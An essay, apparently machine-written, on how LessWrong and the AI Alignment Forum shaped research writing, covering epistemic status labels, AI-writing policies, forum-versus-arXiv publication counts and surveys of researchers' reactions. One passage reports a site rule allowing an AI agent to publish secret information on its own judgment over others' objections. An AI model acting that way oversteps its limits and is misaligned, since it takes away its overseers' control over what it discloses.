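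Hanson also coined terms, including "futarchy", a form of government in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose policies. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist with a large following on LessWrong, once dreamed about a medieval city that ran partly on futarchy. In *About This Website*, he recommends Hanson's papers as imaginative "even if they are wrong".

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog for weeks about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson reasoned from the growth of past economies, including the jumps that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had been developing in his posts. Hanson objected that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, and he wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to a distant future that nobody could check. Yudkowsky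 thought the familiar cases could mislead, because nothing in those economies had ever redesigned its own intelligence.

Hanson's objection applies to the whole method of the Sequences. An idea can feel established just because many people have learned to use its name. Yudkowsky was right that a new kind of thing may need new concepts, but linking essays to one another can't show whether those concepts are good.

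### Habits that became buttons

LessWrong's developers built many of these habits into the website. Yudkowsky's taboo essay started as a plain blog post. Its page on the site now shows 300 points, 133 comments, six tags, an estimated reading time of four minutes, and links to the previous and next essays in its series. Comments have scores too, such as 33 for one by Yudkowsky and minus 21 for one by a reader called brent.

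| Habit | Site feature |
|---|---|
| Praising or dismissing an argument in a reply | Votes on posts and comments |
| Linking to an essay that explains a term | Concept pages, which double as tags for posts on the subject |
| Reading essays in order | Sequences with "previous" and "next" links |
| Recommending a good post | Curation by the moderators |
| Returning to old posts | The annual review |

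LessWrong's concept pages began as a wiki. The edit history for the "taboo" entry goes back to June 2009. In December 2014 Yudkowsky deleted its "See also" links, commenting that he didn't understand what they were doing there. In 2020 the team turned old wiki entries into tags, so that one page could have both a definition and a list of posts.

In the annual review, users look again at posts that are at least a year old. The first review covered 2018, when people published more than 2,000 posts on the site. Users reviewed the best ones in writing, then voted under a system in which each extra vote for the same post uses more of a voter's points. In the standard form of that system, ten votes for one post use as many points as single votes for a hundred posts. The winners went into a set of printed books, *A Map That Reflects the Territory*. Academic conferences give similar "test of time"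 awards, but typically ten years later and to a handful of papers.

Readers can also attach small labels called "reacts" to a comment or even to one claim in it. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Ben Pace (username Benito), one of the site's developers, described removing 11 of them. A label for "I'd bet this is false" was removed because almost nobody who used it made a bet. Readers mostly used it to disagree more emphatically.

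Concept pages help newcomers, but voting may not, because most voters already know the vocabulary and have little reason to reward a paragraph that explains it again. The community has usually responded to inferential distance by helping people catch up on the reading. Volunteers reran the Sequences post by post in 2011 and 2012, with new discussion threads, and a reading group in Berkeley scheduled its 71st session for 24 February 2026.

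### Who invented the epistemic status?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, made the epistemic status label famous. He was one of the most popular writers on LessWrong before he started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013, and a good part of the community's attention went with him. He wrote at great length too, but with more jokes and more patience for outsiders. He also spread terms from elsewhere, such as "motte and bailey", which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined in 2005 for the trick of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. Many people on LessWrong know the term from Alexander.

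He also borrowed the epistemic status, from Gwern, who says in *About This Website* that he "stole" it from a blogger called muflax. In *Epistemic State*, a note last modified on 3 September 2011, muflax (2011) explained why such markers were "everywhere" on his site, so he must have been using them for a while. He is the earliest known user. muflax wanted to keep old texts after changing his mind without people thinking he still endorsed them. The note itself is marked "believed".

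The three writers used the label for different purposes. muflax used it to present an archive honestly. Gwern wanted a rating that readers could compare across essays, so he chose eight fixed expressions, from "certain" through "likely" and "unlikely" to "impossible", based on the vocabulary of intelligence analysts. He uses a separate tag to show how finished a page is. Alexander had no fixed wording and used the label mostly to warn readers that a post was speculative, as in "total conjecture".

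Other bloggers followed Alexander, and some used the line to be witty. Commenters on *Feature Idea Epistemic Status*, a proposal to build the label into LessWrong, complained about this. The commenter quanticle liked the idea of letting authors attach formal claims with probabilities to a post. Adam Zerner defended the free text because he thought even an uninformative joke could show readers the author's attitude.

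In a variant from the post *Epistemic Effort*, writers state how much work they did. Devon Zuegel used both labels in her October 2018 blog post *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*. She described her effort as "low-to-medium", having dictated a draft and read it over once. She admitted that she had started using the labels as a hack to publish half-baked ideas she would otherwise have been uncomfortable sharing.

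One LessWrong user complained that "epistemic status" was needless jargon for "confidence level". Another answered that an author can write "this is in the textbooks" as an epistemic status, to show readers where a claim comes from without giving a probability. The second user seems right, though "how I know this" would say the same thing in plainer words.

The journalist Ezra Klein wondered whether a note of 60% confidence above 5,000 words of aggressive argument makes readers more careful, or makes the author look so self-critical that readers believe everything. Gwern's practice suggests how the second could happen. According to his *Manual of Style*, as of 2026 he tries to avoid hedging in the text, even at the risk of claiming too much, and puts his doubts in the confidence tag instead. Because his tags use a fixed set of words, readers could in principle test them by counting how many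 of his "likely" essays turned out to be right, which they couldn't do with a joke tag.

Gwern also writes in the manual that prose should get more formal as the subject gets weirder, and that writers should save humour and experiments for safe topics. Much early writing about AI broke this rule.

### Writing as testimony

Since 2025, LessWrong's moderators have had to decide what they value in a post, because AI models can now imitate most of it. Gwern had already proposed rules in his *LLM Acceptable Use Policy*, where he compared people who paste in unedited AI text to spammers. (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI that writes text.) LessWrong adopted its own policy on 24 March 2025. The moderators asked authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing. Authors also had to vouch for everything in it and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

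LessWrong later added a stricter rule for first-time writers, who may not use any AI text in their submissions. This rule isn't in the archived early wording of the policy. Moderators also review newcomers' posts before anyone else sees them.

LessWrong's moderators had rewritten the policy by March 2026. When the team announced the change, it admitted that the ban on AI style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that it had enforced this ban fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on established ones.

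| | 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts that a person has edited | Allowed for established users after serious work | Must go in a labelled block |
| Human drafts that an AI has edited | Same as above | Labelled block if the editing was substantial, no label if it was light |
| Research with AI help | Allowed if the author has verified the results | Allowed without a label if the words are the author's own |
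| Enforcement | Mostly against new users | Automatic rejection for all users above a set score on an AI detector |

The 2026 rule rests on the idea that writing is testimony. A reader who sees "I was surprised by this" expects that somebody was surprised. An author who is asked why they are so confident about a claim should not discover, on rereading it, that an AI wrote it and they aren't confident. For one moderator, though, the worst loss was the implied promise that somebody had thought each statement interesting enough to include.

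So the first-person voice has become part of the standard, though it might look like a casual habit. A conference reviewer asks whether the results support the claims and hardly cares whether the researchers were surprised, but LessWrong's moderators want a record of what a particular person thinks and how they came to think it. Such a record can't guarantee that the person is right or even honest, and a detector can at best estimate who chose the words.

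Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, questioned in the comments how the rule applied to his own writing. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini model turn the recording into prose guided by samples of his old posts, and edits the result. As he read the rule, several of his popular posts would have needed an AI label, which he expected people to treat as a warning of "slop". Moderators answered that transcription and light editing were fine, and that all four posts he linked had scored 0.0 on their AI detector. He replied that he hadn't understood this from the policy and suggested rewording it.

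Nanda also asked whether authors could declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard, but didn't trust people to apply it, since even well-regarded users had misjudged their own AI-assisted drafts. He offered to check such posts before publication. Another commenter doubted that human writing met the standard either, because people often reread their own sentences and find that they meant something else.

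The 2025 policy also has a section for AI agents, which is still in force. An agent may submit a post if a human works on it seriously and vouches for the result. The one exception is an agent that has little-known information and has carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. Such an agent may post alone, "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret".

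## What did researchers gain by publishing on forums?

For several years, some alignment researchers published most of their new theory on forums, and at least one employer counted posts as research.

### From an email group to a research forum

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public in March 2015. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how a machine should reason and choose, including when it reasons about itself. According to *Welcome, new contributors*, many of the first users had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory or had written about such topics on LessWrong. MIRI wanted them to work where outsiders could read and join in. It also wanted them to stick to the subject, so futurism, effective altruism, human rationality and "non-technical philosophizing" were normally off-topic, which ruled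 out much of what people wrote on LessWrong.

Some of LessWrong's habits survived on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists eight posts from the forum's private months. The title "Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives" refers to a spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and the "(?)" in "Predictors that don't try to manipulate you(?)" shows the author's doubt. "Uniqueness of UDT for transparent universes" is only for readers who know that UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation.

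MIRI treated these posts as output. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s December Newsletter Is Live* (2015) lists four forum posts and two papers for an academic workshop together under "Research updates". When Nate Soares became MIRI's director that year, somebody asked him how the institute measured its success. After joking about the number of friendly AIs it had produced, he named forum posts first and then papers.

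### Members post, everyone can watch

By 2018 the site had become hard to maintain, newcomers struggled to get started on it, and it served only one approach to alignment. In July, Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team announced a replacement in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. He argued that alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum", though LessWrong had been valuable because newcomers could follow the discussion there.

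The Alignment Forum was a compromise between the two. Administrators invited the members, and only members could post or comment there, but everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Members' votes produced a separate score, which LessWrong showed next to the ordinary one, marked with an omega sign. One LessWrong user hated this "explicit status stratification" and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us".

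The Alignment Forum officially launched on 29 October 2018. Its developers' first priority was "to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence", as quoted on the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, and they thought an online hub for researchers was the best contribution they could make. They said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal instead. They imported everything from MIRI's forum and redirected its old web addresses.

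Habryka described how an outsider could become a member of the Alignment Forum. Members could promote a good post or comment from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. If they often promoted someone's work and voted for it, the software would recommend that person to the moderators for membership.

Few people became members of the AI Alignment Forum. According to its 2021 FAQ, working on alignment professionally was not enough for membership, "even if you are doing really great work". Several existing members had to be excited about a candidate first. The stated reason was trust, since a member can publish without review and promote other people's work. The Forum had about 50 to 100 members both at its launch and in 2021, although several hundred people had contributed by then.

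In August 2021 the Alignment Forum team made it easier for non-members to publish there. A non-member can now submit a post directly and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the post is rejected. In the meantime the post appears on LessWrong, where administrators can see how members react before deciding.

In roughly its first three years, the Forum collected about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or nearly two posts and eight comments a day. This was well above what early users had forecast, though their forecast covered only their own activity.

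### Three posts for every paper?

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured how the field divided its work between the Forum and arXiv. They copied the Forum's 2,138 posts on 21 March 2022 and compiled a list of 707 alignment papers from existing bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches.

To sort these by subject, they used a language model that turns a title and abstract into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. A second program divided the texts into five groups. The researchers then looked at the most frequent authors and words in each group and gave it a name.

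| Group | Subject | Mostly published on | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and mathematics | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | Alignment Forum | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |
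| Agent alignment | AI that acts in an environment, typically trained by rewards | arXiv | Sergey Levine (55) |
| Tool alignment | AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model | arXiv | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |

Researchers mostly published theory on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. However, forum posts often lack an abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues sorted them by their first two to five paragraphs instead. These may differ from an abstract in tone as well as subject, so some of the distance between the groups could come from style.

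Nearly all forum posts also had fewer than five authors, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues suggested several reasons: the Forum didn't let all users add co-authors until 2019, a fast medium discourages large collaborations, and some people listed on papers may have done little of the work. The split by subject could also explain part of the difference, since one person can write a proof but training a large model usually takes a team.

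In Kirchner and colleagues' raw counts, alignment papers on arXiv seemed to fall sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept rising. The team suspected that the fall was an artifact of their data rather than a sign that alignment researchers were giving up on papers, because their list was based on a bibliography from 2020 and they had added the later papers by hand.

They checked this by training a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that those had cited. Given one paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times out of four. It also reliably rejected papers on quantum physics. They then ran it on arXiv's whole artificial intelligence section and kept every paper that scored above 75%. With these 4,621 papers added, the fall disappeared, and the number of papers rose as rapidly as the number of posts.

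The correction also undermines the ratio of three posts to one paper. With the extra papers, arXiv would have 5,328, or about five papers for every two posts. That count is probably too high, because a classifier with this error rate will include many papers that are only close to alignment. The contrast between theory and applied work is more reliable. It would reverse only if the missing papers were mostly theory, and the five groups persisted when Kirchner and colleagues added those papers.

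### Counts since then

Machine learning conferences now publish far more safety research than they did in 2022. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used an AI model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. There were 9 such papers in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 999 in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come.

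These figures leave out forum posts, preprints and workshop papers, where a large part of safety research appears, according to the post itself. A larger collection in *Whose Safety?* (2026) has 69,290 papers, including some from language-processing and fairness conferences, but it also excludes workshop papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, omits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it calls them "central platforms" for certain communities.

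Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes an annual survey that does include posts. For the year to 30 November 2025, its editors went through every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post about AI and a large set of arXiv papers. They collected about 3,300 links and kept 700 to 800. But they chose technical safety work that seemed worth listing, so their total doesn't show how much work appeared in each place. None of these newer counts compares posts with papers as the 2022 study did.

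The forums gave researchers working on agent foundations a readership that the conferences did not. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the conferences were about agent foundations, compared with 657 about interpretability. In 2022, alignment foundations had been the largest of the five groups, with 988 texts. The two categories don't match exactly, but the gap is far too wide for differing definitions to explain. Reviewers may have rejected this kind of work, or researchers may never have submitted it. The count includes only accepted papers, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

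### Fast enough for small ideas

Forum researchers mention speed more than any other benefit. A preprint is nearly as quick to publish, so they save most of the time in the writing. An author with one small idea can explain it in an afternoon, without reviewing earlier work or running experiments to fill an eight-page paper.

When the Alignment Forum's test version opened, participants in MIRI's summer programme spent the first day turning ideas into posts. One of the organisers wanted them to learn that they could just sit down and write one. A similar exercise a year earlier had produced about two posts. This one produced so many that readers asked why the site was suddenly full.

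Some of those readers found the posts hard to digest all at once, and one thought the writers would have received more discussion and encouragement if the posts had come out over several days. The organisers had published everything together partly so that participants would comment on one another's work, but admitted that this happened less than they had hoped.

The Forum was also meant for unfinished thoughts. Its rule of thumb was that anything worth mentioning to a colleague in the lab was welcome. But researchers took their roughest ideas elsewhere, and by 2023 a full post was for ideas that had already held up in a conversation or two. Kirchner and colleagues mention semi-public manuscripts and instant messages as other ways of sharing work. For getting quick feedback on new ideas, one writer in 2023 recommended chat servers, short informal notes, documents sent to friends and, if all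 else failed, an ordinary LessWrong post with "Half-Baked Idea" in the title.

### Shorthand for people who share the background

Habryka wrote that most scientific fields need "high-context discussion", in which specialists skip the basics. Terms like "UDT" (updateless decision theory) make this possible, as technical terms do in physics, where papers are no easier for outsiders to read.

It is less clear that forum posts are short overall. In *An Alignment Journal*, the organisers of the planned journal asked for examples of good philosophical work. A commenter pointed to a speculative series of posts and guessed that it might "boil down by 5x to a good paper". Coined terms shorten sentences, but forums have no page limit, so writers can keep adding sentences.

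Shorthand also works only if readers attach the same meaning to it. In 2023 a forum user argued that alignment researchers didn't, after being frustrated by a discussion of something "obviously bad" that Yudkowsky was supposedly doing. Neither the post that started the discussion nor the tweet it linked to explained what this was. The explanation appeared only in a reply to a commenter who had asked.

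The author argued that alignment is "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not agreed on basic assumptions. They have no textbook to point to, as biologists do when someone rejects evolution, and people who have all read the Sequences still disagree about fundamentals. The author concluded that writers should spell out every step, draw cartoons, explain each idea in several ways, and carry on "to the point of self-parody".

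This is close to Yudkowsky's advice about inferential distance, but aimed at experts writing for other experts. If the author was right, alignment researchers were using the shorthand of a mature science even though their field wasn't one. The author made the point in forum style, writing a sentence about the field's disagreements and linking every word to a different approach to AI safety.

The author later added two corrections at the top. In one, the author admitted that the post itself had "several problems relating to clarity" and accepted that small groups who already share assumptions can get by with less explanation. In the other, the author regretted having said nothing about how to present fragile, unfinished ideas. The corrected version is more convincing, because private terms help five people working on one problem a lot but start to hurt them when they publish the same text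 for several hundred researchers with different approaches.

### Comments as peer review

*An Alignment Journal*, written by the journal's organisers, who know the forums well, calls online publication "extremely rapid" and says that a few papers attract deep scrutiny. But it describes the feedback as "extremely uneven" and says that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. One reason is that universities don't count forum comments as reviewing, so an expert who spends a day on one usually gets no credit for it.

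A 2026 LessWrong post shows how useful comments can be. A former financial trader, about a month into learning the field, announced a database of AI safety papers published since 2020. The trader first asked the AI model Claude to find as many papers as it could, and it found about 350. The next step was to collect some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those. Claude then read and summarised the roughly 3,000 that it classified with confidence as being about AI safety. The database had nearly 4,000 entries.

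The author had warned that this method would miss blog posts and anything else outside the network of academic citations. Commenters showed how much that mattered:

- One asked whether the database included LessWrong posts, many of which they thought were very good. The author replied that an early search had found a couple, but that they hadn't worked out a systematic way to collect the rest.
- The same commenter pointed to the code behind a later version of Kirchner and colleagues' dataset, which already collected forum posts, and encouraged the author to "steal from it".
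- Another named two websites with important interpretability research. The author checked and found that the database lacked two papers from one site and everything from the other.

The author then updated the post to say that they were building a way to include forum posts and blogs, starting from the code that commenters had recommended. A conference reviewer might also have noticed that these sources were missing, but months later, and would have been very unlikely to supply code. A reviewer would probably also have asked how often Claude had misjudged a paper, which matters a great deal for a database built this way.

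The commenter who offered the code said it could not yet collect comments. People who study forum research through a dataset built with it therefore see the posts without the objections, and can't tell which posts survived criticism.

The journal's budget is a rough guide to what good comments are worth. Its organisers considered paying reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with extra for speed and for writing a public summary. An excellent and prompt review of a 20-page paper could earn $1,500, and they thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable. A popular forum post may get similar attention for free. If a post is unpopular, its author can't tell whether readers checked it and found no mistakes or didn't check it at all.

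The journal will also keep some features of the forums. According to *The Alignment Journal*, a 2026 announcement of its editors and scope, manuscripts under review will appear on its homepage, and researchers can volunteer to review one that interests them. Authors must also post a preprint on arXiv or a similar server. The editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, such as theorems or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". This favours the theoretical work that was posted on the Forum. But essays about research agendas, which are common on the Forum, will be rejected without review unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

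### Getting in without a university post

The fifth most prolific author on alignment foundations in Kirchner and colleagues' count was the pseudonymous "Diffractor", with 44 texts. Readers who didn't know the person had no job title or university to go by, so they had to judge the mathematics. The former trader with the database had no doctorate in computer science, but experienced people still replied in the thread.

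Conferences are more open to unknown researchers than their reputation suggests. Reviewers usually cannot see who wrote a paper, so in principle they should treat one from an unknown person the same as one from a famous laboratory. Most newcomers to safety research seem to have arrived through conferences. The 2026 conference count found links to listed safety organisations or funders for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. The method misses perhaps a tenth of the links, which is far too few to change the overall result.

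The main advantage of the forums is that a person can start small. Writing a conference paper requires knowing the conventions, and often having a supervisor and money for computing. A newcomer to LessWrong can begin by correcting an equation in a comment. If the correction is good, a member can promote it to the Alignment Forum, and the newcomer's name becomes familiar. This takes time, but newcomers need permission only to become members.

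### Research that also recruits

Forums also helped build a community, according to a 2024 ethnography of AI safety. The ethnography argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examined four of the group's activities: online community-building (through web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It argued that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

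Their article opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student takes a job building language models to reduce the risks, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the forums. Through these posts, such a reader encounters arguments and also gets to know future colleagues.

The Alignment Forum's developers wouldn't have disputed this, since they listed helping new researchers get started among their main goals. The ethnography describes how the process works but doesn't measure how many people it brought in. It also suggests caution about the comments, because agreement is weaker evidence that an argument is right when the same people write the posts, vote on them and advise newcomers on their careers. According to the subtitle of Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*,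 researchers who built their own intellectual world got rid of academia's baggage and "perhaps, some of its strengths".

Somebody shared the ethnography on LessWrong, where a reader found the introduction "fairly hard to read", objected to the large blocks of text and couldn't find the main point. The person who posted the link explained that it wasn't their paper.

The main point was in the third sentence of the abstract, after "we contend that", a phrase an academic reader would have been looking for. A LessWrong reader expects short paragraphs and an early statement of what they will learn, and this one gave up on a text that followed the normal rules of its field. So academic prose can put off forum readers too, for reasons that have little to do with whether they accept the argument.

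### "How we tend to talk"

People inside these communities have complained about the writing for years. In 2023 a non-native English speaker told the EA Forum that its writing style was bad. They had studied in English and could read academic texts, but found most of the comments so taxing that they usually avoided them. As evidence, they reported "a whole lot of syllables" in a passage they had run through an online tool that measures the complexity of language.

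This reader disliked that the comments felt "like academic papers", whereas critics usually complain that forum style isn't academic enough. Both complaints can be fair, because a professor may find a text too casual if it lacks citations and definitions, while someone reading in a second language may find the same text too difficult because of its long words and nested qualifications.

The replies were divided. One commenter agreed and pointed out that people who read English as a second language outnumber native speakers by about three to one. Another reader listed several hard words from that comment, including "inhibit" and "subtlety", and the commenter replied that the irony was deliberate. A third person, also not a native speaker, liked the nuanced style and feared that simpler writing would make the site more like Twitter. Others ranked clarity and precision above accessibility. One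 thought it was sometimes better to convey an idea accurately to a few people than to oversimplify it for many.

On LessWrong, another author pleaded with members to write for "normal people", meaning anyone not immersed in the site's culture. The author argued that a useful post would then reach more people, while unfamiliar words make a visitor think "this is not for me". Writers who couldn't do this, the author said, should at least link each term to an explanation.

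One commenter objected to the goal itself, arguing that ideas get distorted as they spread and that newcomers then bring the distorted versions into the discussion. Members who expect a large audience also become afraid to say unpopular things, the commenter said, and "the higher shock levels become entirely out of reach" (a reference to Yudkowsky's old scale). Someone replied that people who want privacy should use a private forum, because an employer who finds a controversial post through Google won't be put off by not knowing the term "Moloch", a community nickname for destructive competition that nobody wants but nobody can stop.

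That answer seems right about privacy, since jargon keeps out well-meaning visitors but does little to stop a determined critic. The worry about distortion is harder to dismiss, but a plain explanation by the author would probably be misunderstood less than a difficult text that other people have to paraphrase.

None of these writers seems to have meant to be obscure. When the journal's organisers first announced their plans on LessWrong, a reader remarked that the post seemed "addressed to" that community, not to the wider group of researchers who might publish in the journal. The organisers, who hoped to bridge the two groups, were surprised and asked which parts might exclude other scientists. The reader gave examples of wording and assumptions that an ordinary academic wouldn't share. The organisers replied that they hadn't been aiming at LessWrong, that this was "just how we tend to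 talk", and that they would work on sounding more conventional.

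## Did the style put academic readers off?

An academic who opens a forum post and gives up after two paragraphs may have disliked any of four things:

- *Wording*: coined terms, jokes, long paragraphs, the author's "I".
- *Kind of argument*: a thought experiment, for example, where the reader wanted data.
- *Venue*: some researchers don't take a blog or forum seriously, whatever is on it.
- *Standing*: the reader has never heard of the author, or has heard nothing good.

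Editing the sentences only improves the wording. A reader may fully understand a post and still think it is wrong, which isn't a complaint about style.

Many researchers never read a forum post, so the prose can't have put them off. Samuel Bowman, then a professor of language processing at New York University, got the impression at conferences in his field that "a pretty large majority" either hadn't heard the arguments about AI risk or saw no connection with their own work. In *Why don't most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?*, an academic philosopher said their partner had attended a major machine learning conference where nobody mentioned LessWrong or Yudkowsky.

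Testing the effect of wording alone would mean giving half of a group of machine learning researchers a forum post and the other half a plainer version of the same argument, with the same author's name and on the same site. Nobody seems to have done this with AI safety writing. In the existing evidence, at least two of the possible causes, such as wording, author and site, nearly always change together.

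### Eight introductions, 28 readers

The nearest thing to a test is a pilot study by Vael Gates, a social scientist, and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, who posted their results in December 2022. They picked people at random from the authors of papers at three big machine learning conferences in 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and showed them introductions to AI safety. Twenty-eight took part. They rated the introductions from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. This was the overall order:

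1. *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, wrote for his own blog and also posted on LessWrong. Participants read the introduction and the first three posts.
2. A recorded talk by Gates (2022) on how AI researchers see the present and future of AI.
3. An essay (2022) asking researchers in language processing to engage with AI safety, which Bowman wrote for a group blog at NYU.
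4. *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021), a LessWrong post by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.
5. "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014), a short piece for the website Edge by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook.
6. A talk on alignment research (2019) by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, with a transcript on effective altruism websites.
7. An essay on why alignment could be hard (2021) by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which appeared on a colleague's blog.
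8. A recorded talk on AI systems that seek power (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the same foundation.

The order is rough. The second and third were about level, and so were the fourth and fifth.

A blog series ranked first, and the other two blog essays ranked third and seventh, so being on a blog wasn't enough by itself to make a text do badly. The one item written for LessWrong ranked in the middle. But the participants had agreed to look at whatever they were given. Some might never click on a link to a blog otherwise, and a study like this can't detect that.

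The authors' standing in AI fits the ranking fairly well. Four of the top five built or studied AI systems for a living, and the bottom two didn't. The exceptions are Christiano, who came sixth despite working at OpenAI, and Gates, who came second without being an AI researcher. Gates was running the survey, so participants may have rated the talk higher out of politeness. The talk also had the unusual advantage of telling AI researchers what other AI researchers thought. One reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, which would have isolated the effect of standing, but the designers doubted they would have the money, the time or enough access to researchers.

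Some criticisms recurred in participants' written answers. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on fears or human extinction, and they wanted the authors to be "realistic" rather than "speculative" and to offer empirical evidence. These complaints are about the authors' standing, the kind of argument and the subject, not jargon, jokes or length. But this is weaker evidence that the style didn't put readers off than it looks, because Gates and Burns had chosen fairly short pieces, most of them aimed at machine learning researchers and none about updateless decision theory.

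The dislike of philosophy is also less simple than it sounds, because one of the winning posts defends thought experiments. Steinhardt complains that people who discuss how AI might fail usually reason from existing systems or from humans, and he proposes thought experiments as a third starting point. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) had already prepared readers for this with the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a large enough change in quantity can produce something different in kind. Perhaps machine learning researchers will tolerate a thought experiment if it follows familiar examples, or if it comes from a machine learning professor, but the pilot can't distinguish between these explanations.

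A commenter on the results raised a more serious objection, that the winner hardly talks about AI risk. The commenter estimated that only part of the last post participants read does so, and argued that an article on another subject could have won. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with a text, which gives uncontroversial texts a large advantage. They weren't asked whether a text had changed their minds.

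The separate ratings are more useful here than the overall order. Readers found Cotra's essay as informative as the pieces by Schulman and Russell, but agreed with it less than with either. If her prose had been the problem, they would probably have said they learned little from it. They seem to have followed the explanation but not believed it. The essay is also in plain English, and its main analogy is an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. With 28 people, a gap like this could be due to chance, but it suggests that the wording wasn't the problem.

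### Who has heard of instrumental convergence?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered, about two thirds of them academics. They rated each term on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows how many had never heard of each term or had only heard of it, the two lowest steps on the scale.

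| Term | Area | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
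| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

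The abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The published figures don't show how many had never heard of it.

Not knowing a specialist term is normal, even for experts, so it is weak evidence that the writing style put them off. Four in ten of these experts knew as little about Markov random fields, a statistical tool taught in ordinary machine learning courses.

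Respondents who knew AI safety terms were somewhat less likely to dismiss the risks. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with agreement with that statement, so it statistically accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the correlation was −0.23, or about 5% of the variation. Familiarity with the terms was barely related to whether respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of the sample thought they should be.

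Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, more than from disagreeing with it. Maybe so, but that wouldn't make jargon the cause:

- Someone who has never met the phrase "instrumental convergence" can't have stopped reading because of it. The people who matter for this question are those who met it, disliked it and left, and the survey doesn't identify them.
- Worried people read more about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary on the way, so the opinion may come first.
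- Roughly a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through a safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were worried, and a group like that can produce a weak correlation almost on its own.

Respondents could also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis.

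The survey also included a small experiment. Each person read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. One text was an excerpt from the Russell piece that Gates and Burns had used. Another came from the Bill Joy essay whose warning SL4 subscribers had discussed in 2000. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of how soon very powerful AI might arrive. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

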